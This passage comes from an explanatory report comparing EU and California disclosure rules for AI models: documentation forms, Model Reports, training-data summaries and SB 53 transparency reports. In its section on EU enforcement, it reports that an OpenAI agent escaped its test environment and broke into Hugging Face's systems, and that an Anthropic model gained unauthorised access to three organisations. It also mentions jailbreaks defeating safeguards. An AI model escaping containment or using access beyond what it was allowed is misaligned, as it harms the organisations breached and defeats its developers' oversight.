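This matches the declared figure. If the provider had declared 5 × 10^23, the AI Office would have had good reason to ask why. A national authority would know only that Heron has 15 to 50 billion parameters and was trained on about 10^13 tokens, so its estimate would range from 9 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^24. Siskin's maker cannot do this calculation because its version of the form has no token count.

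The calculation can expose a careless mistake or a clumsy lie, but it would not catch a provider that had understated both the tokens and the compute.

### What the public sees and what the form lacks

The Transparency chapter requires signatories to publish only the contact information that the AI Office and downstream providers need to request documentation. It encourages them to consider publishing more. The Act separately requires every provider to publish a summary of training content.

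Downstream providers should receive their part of the form without having to ask. The model provider gives authorities their parts only when the AI Office requests them, either for itself or for a national authority. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and may cover only the entries strictly necessary at the time. The model provider updates the form when relevant facts change and keeps the old versions.

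The form has no entry for test results, known limitations or performance by group. Oliver and Bommasani based it on Section 1 of Annex XI and Annex XII, which do not list them either. A provider can therefore complete every entry without revealing how often the model outputs fabricated information, or whether it works as well in Polish as in English.

This matters to Siskin's maker because its own file for a high-risk system must eventually cover accuracy for particular groups and possible discrimination. The company can test Siskin itself, but Heron's provider may already know of a weakness that those tests would miss. Under the Code, the company can request further information it needs to understand the model's limitations or comply with the Act, but the provider may withhold trade secrets. It is also difficult for a small company to know what to ask without a list of the tests the provider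 ran.

A downstream provider that gets an inadequate answer can now complain to the AI Office, which has opened a channel for reports of shortcomings in a provider's technical documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business daily Yicai.

### The Model Report

The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires a Model Report, which includes test results, for models with systemic risk. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other risks.

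| Part of the report | Required contents |
|---|---|
| Model and behaviour | Architecture, abilities, tendencies, training method and data; actual and expected uses, including use in developing other models; differences between versions; the rules the model should follow, with its standing instructions |
| Reasons for proceeding | Why the risks are acceptable and with what safety margin; foreseeable conditions under which this argument would fail; how the company made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it |
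| Risks and safeguards | How the company identified and estimated the risks; all relevant test results, with methods and scoring; random samples of the model's outputs; safeguards and their limits; protection against theft; development plans for the next six months |
| Outside reports | Available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, or an explanation of why no external evaluator took part |
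| Changes in the wider risk picture | For example, new training methods that sharply improve abilities, or signs that a safeguard has become less effective |

The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. The provider may redact the report only where national security law requires it. If the AI Office accepts that the provider is acting in good faith, the provider may submit the full report up to 15 working days late, but it must first submit an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any changes in the wider risks.

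A company has to revise the report if it has grounds to believe its case for release no longer holds. Possible grounds include a jailbreak that defeats the main safeguard or an upgrade that makes the model much better at hacking. When the company plans such an upgrade itself, it must finish the revision before releasing it. The AI Office receives each revised report within five working days. For their most capable models, companies update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

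Under Measure 10.2, a signatory has to publish only a summary of the report, and only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary gives a high-level description of the results and safeguards, and the signatory may remove anything that would weaken its protections or reveal sensitive commercial information. The measure sets no deadline for publication. No summary is necessary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already gone through the full assessment. The signatory makes the first judgement about what is necessary, so it could publish a few pages, or nothing, and still argue that it had complied.

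### How it compares with a system card

The Model Report covers fewer subjects than the GPT-4 system card but must give more evidence on them. It must cover false statements, bias, privacy and economic effects only if they bear on a systemic risk, and it need not include results by group.

The company has much less freedom to choose what to show about the risks it does cover. A Model Report must include at least five random samples from each relevant test, rather than hand-picked examples like those in OpenAI's card, and the AI Office can demand more. Five samples are too few to estimate how often something happens, but they may reveal that a test was badly designed. For example, a reader could notice from the raw output that a model scored zero on a hacking task because its tools had crashed.

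The Model Report must also describe how the company drew out the model's full abilities during testing, because testers who make little effort can miss dangerous ones. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the limits on ARC's tests of GPT-4, but in a Model Report, the company must describe the access and resources that its own testers and outside evaluators had.

System cards typically describe what a company tested and which safeguards it added, but not why it considered the result good enough. The Code requires the company to justify that judgment and to describe the circumstances that would undermine the justification. After an accident, an authority can use the justification to check whether the company had foreseen the cause.

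Many system cards have become more detailed since 2023, and a company can use the same tests and text in its system card and in the documentation it sends to the AI Office. However, it can drop a section from its next system card without breaking the Code, as long as the AI Office still receives the information.

### Who signed

Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) noted that companies that stay outside the Code do not get the legal certainty it offers. They must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in some other way. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) added that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

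On 1 August 2025, the Commission announced 26 signatories (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller European companies, for which the safety chapter matters little in practice unless they develop a model with systemic risk.

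xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter. It therefore promised to submit Model Reports, but must find its own way to meet the ordinary documentation duties and the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among the signatories either. Annexes XI and XII apply to all of these companies if they offer their models in the EU, except for models covered by the open-source exemption.

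Under the Transparency chapter, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory's completed form breaches the Act.

### The first months of enforcement

Until August 2026, the AI Office could ask providers for documents but could not compel them to comply. Since then, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request can also lead to a fine.

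The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose model providers in the EU, discusses the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He had found the supervisors very cooperative before August, but concluded from the requests that they now expected providers to have the necessary documentation ready.

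Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that developers of the most advanced models had to explain, among other things, how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data. A company that ignores a first request can receive a second, and then a fine if it still does not answer.

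These questions mostly concern the subjects of the Model Report and the copyright rules. Virkkunen did not mention the entries on the Model Documentation Form, and the requests are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Office has examined any provider's ordinary technical file.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents. The AI Office considered these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). A Commission spokesman had warned in September that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according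 to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Lawyers quoted in the press argue that the AI Office therefore has no authority over testing. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its main training run, which suggests that the duties of a provider who later releases the model extend back to its development. If the lawyers are right, a company might not have to document even a serious incident involving a model it never released.

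In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That month, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

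### Should the files stay confidential?

The best argument for confidentiality is that it gives authorities information that voluntary publication did not. The Model Documentation Form has an entry relevant to every item that OpenAI withheld about GPT-4, from its size to its training data. A company that knows the law protects its answers has less reason to fight the duty or to answer vaguely.

Security is a good reason to withhold parts of the Model Report. Random samples from a weapons test, for example, could contain dangerous instructions. An inspector checking protections against theft needs to know which employees can copy the model's weights, but if this were published, a foreign intelligence service would know whom to approach.

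Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. Lawyers and marketing staff are likely to soften a public admission that a model might help a novice plan a cyberattack, because journalists, investors and opponents in court could use it. But OpenAI still published some embarrassing failures in its GPT-4 system card. A company may also put little effort into a confidential file if it expects that nobody will ever request it.

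The case for secrecy is much weaker for some entries on the form. Training energy is as confidential as the reasons for a model's design, although a total in megawatt-hours would tell a competitor far less about how to build the model. People whom a product such as Siskin might reject have an obvious interest in how the training data was checked for bias, and a general description of those checks would seldom help an attacker. The Code could have made such entries public and kept the rest confidential, but it leaves the decision to each company.

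Secrecy also leaves the AI Office and a few national authorities to find any mistakes without help from the researchers and competitors who could check published test results. The November letter to EU leaders objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called for the capacity to verify their claims about compute use and test results.

Test results are easier to verify than compute figures. The Act allows the AI Office to access and evaluate a model, and the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support this work. The office could repeat a cybersecurity test from a Model Report and compare the scores. To check a compute figure, it would need other evidence, such as the provider's computer logs or data centre bills, because it cannot repeat a training run that cost hundreds of millions of euros.

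## Public summaries of training data in the EU and California

The documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for general-purpose models is generally confidential. The main exception is Article 53(1)(d), which requires every provider to publish a summary of the content used to train its model. California's AB 2013 imposes a similar duty on developers of generative AI. Both laws require developers to disclose some information of the kind that OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 in 2023.

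### The EU template

Providers must use a form that the European Commission issued on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that the summary should help copyright owners and others exercise their legal rights. The summary covers every stage of training, including later fine-tuning, but not documents that a finished model retrieves to answer a question.

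The first of the template's three parts identifies the provider and the model, and describes the types of data, their languages and the latest collection date. The provider gives the amount of each type by ticking one of three boxes. For text, the boxes are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The provider of Heron, the imaginary model trained on 11 trillion tokens, would tick the top box, and so would a provider that used ten times as many tokens. More precise figures appear only in the confidential Model Documentation Form.

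The second part covers the sources, with a different level of detail for each:

| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, meaning over 3% of the public data of its type; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there are any licences, and for which types of data |
| Other private datasets | Names only if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
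| Data scraped from the web | Crawler names, purpose and behaviour; dates; kinds of content and site; the most-scraped domains |
| User data | Whether the provider used conversations with the model or data from its other products, which products, and which types of data |
| Synthetic data (output from other AI models) | Names of the models if they are on the market; information about any others |
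| Anything else | A description, for example of scanned documents or data that people labelled for the provider |

In the third part, the provider explains how it respected copyright owners' opt-outs from data mining and how it removed illegal content.

The most specific rule covers the domains a provider scraped. The provider ranks them by the amount of content it took from each and lists the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large company that scraped 2 million domains would have to list 200,000, and a small one only 1,000. An illustrator with a small website would probably not find it on either list. The rule also excludes ready-made collections such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. If a provider got the illustrator's pages from Common Crawl, it only has to name the archive.

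The Commission asks providers for little information about licensed data because the rightsholders already know about the contracts they signed. A newspaper publisher would know, but a freelance journalist whose articles the publisher licensed is less likely to. The template also doesn't require providers to list individual works or reveal how much of the data came from each source. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a domain missing from the list.

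The summary is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the provider trains the model further, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a major change. The AI Office won't check whether a provider used a particular work.

### California's AB 2013

Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, a year before SB 53, and developers have had to comply since 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, which contains the current text, a developer must post documentation on its website with a "high-level summary" of its datasets. The summary covers at least 12 items:

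1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, for which a range is enough
4. the types of data points or labels
5. whether the data include anything under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
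9. whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
10. when the data were collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

California's law applies to systems released since 2022 that Californians can use, including free ones. It exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. It sets no minimum company size and has no general exemption for open models (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

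AB 2013 also covers companies that substantially modify someone else's system, which can include fine-tuning it. Suppose the maker of Siskin, the imaginary hiring tool, fine-tunes Heron to write job advertisements and sells the result in the EU and California. In the EU, the company would have to publish a summary only if the fine-tuning used more than about a third as much compute as Heron's original training. In California, it would probably need one if the fine-tuning materially changed how the system performed.

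*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bill became weaker after industry groups objected that it was vague and threatened trade secrets. Legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary", allowed ranges for the number of data points and limited the bill to generative AI.

California's law sets no penalty and assigns no agency to enforce it. The state's attorney general would probably have to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act for a company with a turnover of €1 billion is €30 million. Private parties can sue in California only if the missing disclosure itself cost them money, and they cannot collect penalties. The California Department of Justice has asked for funds to monitor compliance.

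### What remains of the datasheet

Both laws require some of the same information as the datasheet, the 2018 format for documenting datasets, but a developer provides it for all of a model's training data together, so one summary can cover thousands of datasets.

| Datasheet question | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | Yes, in varying detail | Yes, sources or owners |
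| How and when did the creators collect them? | Yes, mainly for scraped data | Dates only |
| Do they include personal data? | Yes for user data; partly for other sources | Yes or no |
| Did the people concerned consent? | No | No |
| Who labelled the data, and for what pay? | No | No, only the types of labels |
| How did the creators clean the data? | Mainly the removal of illegal content | Whether and why |
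| Are the data representative? | Languages; other characteristics if readily available | No |
| Which uses are the data unsuitable for? | No | No |

The questions about sources, collection and personal data remain in some form, but the question about consent is gone, although the EU template covers copyright opt-outs. An opt-out protects only people who know about it and use it, and the person in a photograph often doesn't run the website where it appears. Shen and colleagues link consent to a different law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They cite no AI law that requires developers to disclose who labelled their data or how much those workers earned.

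Suitability matters most to companies that build on a model. Siskin's maker might learn that Heron's data included "professional documents", but not whether the data included enough CVs from nurses or welders to judge such applicants fairly. The second item in AB 2013 comes closest to requiring this information, but it lets a developer explain why its data are useful without mentioning what they are unsuitable for.

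### What companies have filed

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model's release in the EU. OpenAI selected the largest size range for text, images, audio and video. It named its crawler, GPTBot, and three of its own models that had produced synthetic data. Common Crawl is the only public dataset it named.

The template asks for the most-scraped domains, but OpenAI listed only kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources. The template also asks whether the provider has signed licences with rightsholders, with boxes for "Yes" and "No". OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and explained that its partnerships may include access to archives or the right to show content to users. Readers can't tell from this answer whether OpenAI paid any particular publisher for training data.

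OpenAI's answers on user data are easy to misread. It ticked "No" for conversations with the AI model and "Yes" for data from other products, naming ChatGPT as an example. It may have taken the first question to mean GPT-6 Astra itself, which had no public users before its release. A ChatGPT user reading only the first answer could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not trained the model on anyone's chats.

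Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has similar gaps. Its entry on domains mentions endings such as .com and .org, which exclude almost no websites. The summary doesn't name the models that produced the synthetic data, although the template requires this for models on the market. It does disclose that some of the data came from "acquired physical texts", but doesn't list their titles. It also discloses that Anthropic may use data from employees' work with internal models.

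A website owner can use these summaries to find out which crawler to block, and can search Common Crawl's public index for their site, although a match would not prove that the pages survived the developer's filtering. Because the summaries follow a common form, anyone can also compare an answer with the instructions and see what is missing. Both companies appear not to have met the template's requirements for domain lists.

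Many companies were slow to publish anything. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Recommendations* (2026), written before enforcement began, called the lack of available summaries the most prominent problem. The first versions of OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 are dated 29 and 30 July 2026, just before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers and almost a year after the duty to publish began. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, a later count, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin found 80 summaries. It scored them for transparency and usefulness, and found that many problems came from vague or incomplete answers.

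The Californian documents are often even vaguer. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers its systems together, lists the sources as public data, data from partners, information from users and trainers, and synthetic data, and gives the size as "trillions of tokens". Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube, and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and some personal information. Inflection AI, a smaller developer, at least follows the law's list item by item in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025).

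Shen and colleagues considered Anthropic's Californian document more detailed than OpenAI's or Google's. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston argued from the document's style that a chatbot had written it. Even if he is right, this doesn't show that the content is wrong. The law firm Goodwin (2026) observed that many developers had apparently been waiting to see what OpenAI and Anthropic would publish, and expected them to take a similar approach.

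### Three disclosure fallacies

In January 2026, as AB 2013 took effect, Shen and colleagues at Stanford argued that laws on training data rest on three mistaken assumptions. They call the resulting problems the specification, enforcement and impact gaps.

The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. From a general description, people can learn that a model was trained on personal data or copyrighted books. A novelist who wants to know whether her own book was included needs a way to look it up. The paper calls this membership access, and no current policy requires it. Checking whether the data represent society takes a large random sample or the whole dataset. Even that would not establish whether the model is fair, because developers may or may not correct for skewed data during training.

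The enforcement gap is that no one can make companies publish accurate information. The paper's main evidence comes from American food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI documentation. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products had inaccurate labels for vitamin A and C content, but it later stopped random checks. It obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

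An inspector who can only question a model cannot reliably confirm or disprove the developer's summary of its training data. A model may have memorized a text without ever reproducing it, so failing to extract the text is only weak evidence that it was not in the training data. A model can also generate a passage word for word without having been trained on it, by combining fragments of other texts.

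The impact gap arises when accurate information changes nothing. American home buyers get so many disclosure forms that they struggle to understand the risks of a loan. Consumers who object to scraped data may also find that every good model depends on it. Companies may even respond perversely by over-reporting. After US law required food labels to list sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient because doing so was less risky for companies. An AI developer could likewise state that its data "may include" everything, much as Google did.

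Most of this evidence is drawn from analogies, and the paper doesn't measure whether any AI summary changed what a customer or developer did. Its account of enforcement fits California better than the EU, where a regulator has enforcement powers and can impose large fines. But the EU summaries filed since then support its argument about specification. Even with a complete list of domains, the novelist could not determine whether a model had been trained on her book.

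Shen and colleagues propose that each law pursue one clear goal and require companies to file in a common format on a shared website. They say a single agency with enough staff should enforce each law, with penalties proportionate to the violation. They want disclosures written for journalists, academics and campaign groups who can interpret them for the public. They also call for research on ways to check summaries without publishing the data. One method is to plant unique marker texts, or "canaries", in a dataset and look for traces of them in finished models. Another is for a developer to commit cryptographically to a dataset before training and later prove that it used nothing else.

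### Trade secrets and copyright lawsuits

Developers reply that their choice of data is one of the main things that set their models apart. xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, made this argument when it sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". It later said that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect.

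This argument is strongest for the exact data mix and selection methods, which the EU template leaves out. It is much weaker for a yes-or-no answer about personal information. But AB 2013 doesn't specify how detailed an answer must be, and it has no provision for redacting trade secrets. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that SB 53 has one and says it reduces the risk of such lawsuits.

Copyright gives developers another reason to disclose little. A detailed summary could help an author sue, and US courts have not settled whether training on copyrighted works without permission is lawful. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer may rationally prefer a small penalty for poor disclosure to a large copyright claim. In December 2025, OpenAI urged California's legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data. Its representative pointed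 to the company's contracts with news organizations such as the Associated Press (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025)). These contracts help the publishers that have them, but other authors still cannot find out whether they have a claim. The EU summary is explicitly meant to help rightsholders enforce their rights, so the risk of lawsuits is a poor reason to leave it vague.

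xAI's lawsuit also claims that AB 2013 is too vague, that it takes the company's property without compensation and that it violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak. California replies that the summaries are factual product information, which the state has more freedom to require, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The state's defence is somewhat awkward. The more it stresses that a general description is enough, the harder it becomes to explain how the summaries would help consumers compare products.

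On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), from the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, describes the institute's brief supporting a more relaxed test for laws that give consumers accurate information.

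The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. According to Popular AI, the court had not ruled by 28 November. It is deciding only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the lawsuit continues. The constitutional questions remain open, and developers must still publish their summaries.

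## California's transparency report, 2024 to 2025

AB 2013 covers training data. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, covers the release of the most powerful models, and developers can make the required disclosures in the system cards or model cards they already publish. Legislators settled on this approach after Newsom vetoed a much stricter bill, and they removed some of the most revealing disclosure requirements in the weeks before SB 53 passed.

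### The veto of SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both SB 53 and the bill that Newsom vetoed, SB 1047. The earlier bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. A developer would have needed a safety protocol before training began, and the ability to shut the model down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and the public would have received redacted copies of the records, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Much like the EU's technical file, those records would have been evidence that a company had met separate safety duties.

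Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but warned that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He wanted a new law to rest on evidence about how AI and its risks were developing, and asked three experts to lead the work: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

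### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025 and did not endorse any bill. Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers, also worked on the EU's Model Documentation Form. The group recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers, who know the most about their models, publish what they know and outsiders can check it.

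The report identifies five subjects on which developers disclosed too little. For three of them, it cites average scores from the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index.

| Subject | What the public should be able to learn | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Whether the developer scraped the data, licensed them or paid people to produce them | 32% |
| Safety practices | The risks, the measures against them and how the two relate | 47% for risks, 31% for measures |
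| Security practices | How the developer prevents the theft of unreleased weights | – |
| Testing before release | The results, how much time and access outside testers had, whether the developer paid them and what they could disclose | – |
| Effects after release | How people use the model across the economy | 15% |

SB 53 later addressed safety, security and testing, but it does not require developers to publish anything about how people use their models.

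Much of the report's evidence that risks were growing came from developers' own cards. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude 3.7 that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards. Google disclosed in its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote in its card for o3 and o4-mini that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Voluntary cards can therefore be useful to lawmakers, but lawmakers depended heavily on what each company chose to include.

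The report argues that publishing such information costs companies fairly little, because they already produce much of it internally. It also considers the risk that a court will strike down a disclosure law for forcing companies to speak. A law is more likely to survive if it requires uncontroversial facts and imposes no undue burden. This favours requiring items such as a release date or a test result over a company's opinion of its own safety.

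The report also discusses the danger of "transparency washing", in which companies publish more information but nothing else improves. It therefore recommends independent checks and legal protection for researchers who test models without the developer's permission. Companies' terms of service often forbid such research, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for this protection. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers but gives outside researchers no equivalent protection.

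### The July bill

Until July 2025, SB 53 covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener announced in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that the bill would also require the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations. He said this would turn the companies' existing voluntary commitments into law, so that every company would have to follow the same rules.

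A week later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed further requirements, and Wiener agreed to them. The committee had noticed that model cards "vary widely in detail and depth", which can make one model look safer than another only because its card is written differently. It wanted developers to disclose the thresholds they used to decide that a model had become dangerous, and whether the model had reached them. Outside experts could then test the model against the same thresholds.

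The committee also added a requirement for annual audits, comparing companies that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. Few firms could audit an AI developer in 2025, so the requirement would not have begun until 2030.

### What every frontier developer must publish

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Section 22757.12(c) of the state's Business and Professions Code requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists seven items that every frontier developer must include in the report.

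Suppose that the provider of Heron, the imaginary language model, trains a successor called Heron 2 with 2 × 10^26 operations. The company has generous investors but an annual revenue of only $40 million, so it has to publish only these seven items:

| Item | What the company could publish |
|---|---|
| (A) The developer's website | A link to its home page |
| (B) A way for a person to communicate with the developer | A link to a contact form |
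| (C) Release date | 3 March 2026 |
| (D) Supported languages | English, Spanish, French and German |
| (E) Types of output | Text and images |
| (F) Intended uses | Writing, programming and data analysis |
| (G) Generally applicable restrictions or conditions on use | Users must be adults and may not break the law |

The whole report consists of two links and 26 words, and it lists no test results or known weaknesses. Item (G) covers rules for users, such as a minimum age, but not the model's limitations, such as frequent mistakes in German. The maker of the hiring tool Siskin could not tell from the report whether Heron 2 was good at judging CVs. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, contrasts this duty with similar ones in the EU, where developers give such information directly to regulators. California requires developers to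 publish it, but most of the items are facts that a company would advertise anyway.

### The four summaries for large developers

If the provider's revenue exceeded $500 million, it would also have to include summaries of:

1. its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, conducted under its frontier AI framework
2. the results of those assessments
3. the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
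4. other steps it took to fulfil the framework's requirements for the model.

Because affiliates' revenue counts, a start-up that a large company controls would owe the longer report.

The summaries depend heavily on the framework, which the company writes itself. It must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices
- setting and testing danger thresholds
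- reducing the risks it finds
- reviewing its assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using outside evaluators
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased weights
- responding to safety incidents
- making sure that staff follow the framework
- managing the risks of internal use.

The company chooses the thresholds and the tests. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

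The assessments cover only catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A large developer can therefore leave out hallucinations, bias and privacy, which all had their own entries in the GPT-4 system card.

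Section 22757.12(c) sets no minimum length for the summaries. A large developer could write: "We assessed whether Heron 2 could help make weapons, commit serious crimes unsupervised or escape our control. It stayed below our danger thresholds. One outside company tested it for two weeks. Our safety board approved the release." This addresses all four points without naming a test or giving a score, though a court might consider it too thin to count as a summary.

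The law also leaves room for judgment about when a report is due. Large developers explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, but the law does not define the term for smaller developers. A company does not need to publish a report for a model that it keeps for its own use or gives to outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it.

### When a system card counts as the report

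Under paragraph (c)(3), a developer complies if it publishes the required information as part of a larger document, "including a system card or model card". Google researchers and Meta introduced these names for voluntary documents. The act does not define either name, and it doesn't need to, because compliance depends on including every required item, whatever the document's title or length. A 200-page system card that omits the supported languages therefore falls short.

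Some developers have released a model first and published its card later. The required items must now be public by the day of release, but the company can add the rest of the card afterwards or omit it.

Paragraph (c)(4) encourages but does not require developers to make disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices", so no one can be fined for ignoring it. The act does not explain which practices are best. Legislators probably included the paragraph to show that they did not consider the list a model of good reporting. The framework requirement is slightly stronger, because a large developer must describe its approach to incorporating best practices.

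### Redactions, false statements and penalties

A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. This improves on ordinary system cards, from which a company can omit a subject without telling anyone. However, a large developer may seldom need to redact anything, because it can leave sensitive details out of a summary.

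The law forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. This ban is not limited to the transparency reports they must publish, so it appears to cover the voluntary parts of a system card, and probably blog posts and interviews too. The law also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks.

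An exception covers statements that a developer made honestly and on reasonable grounds. Suppose a large developer reports that its model cannot give expert-level help with a biological weapon, and researchers later prove that it can. The developer has a defence if it believed its statement and had tested the model sensibly, but not if its staff knew that the model had scored zero only because the testing software had crashed.

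Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. For a company with revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is at least 3%. California's penalty applies only to large developers, so Heron 2's provider, which is smaller, would break the law if it published no report but would face no fine under the act.

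### What changed between July and September

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in September that legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weaker law to lobbying by the technology industry. The table compares the bill with the committee's July amendments and the final law.

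| Subject | July bill | Law signed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that must report | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $100 million | All developers above 10^26 operations, with a shorter report for those with revenue of $500 million or less |
| Seven basic items | None | Required |
| Risk assessments | Results, and why the evidence supports them | Summaries of the assessments and results |
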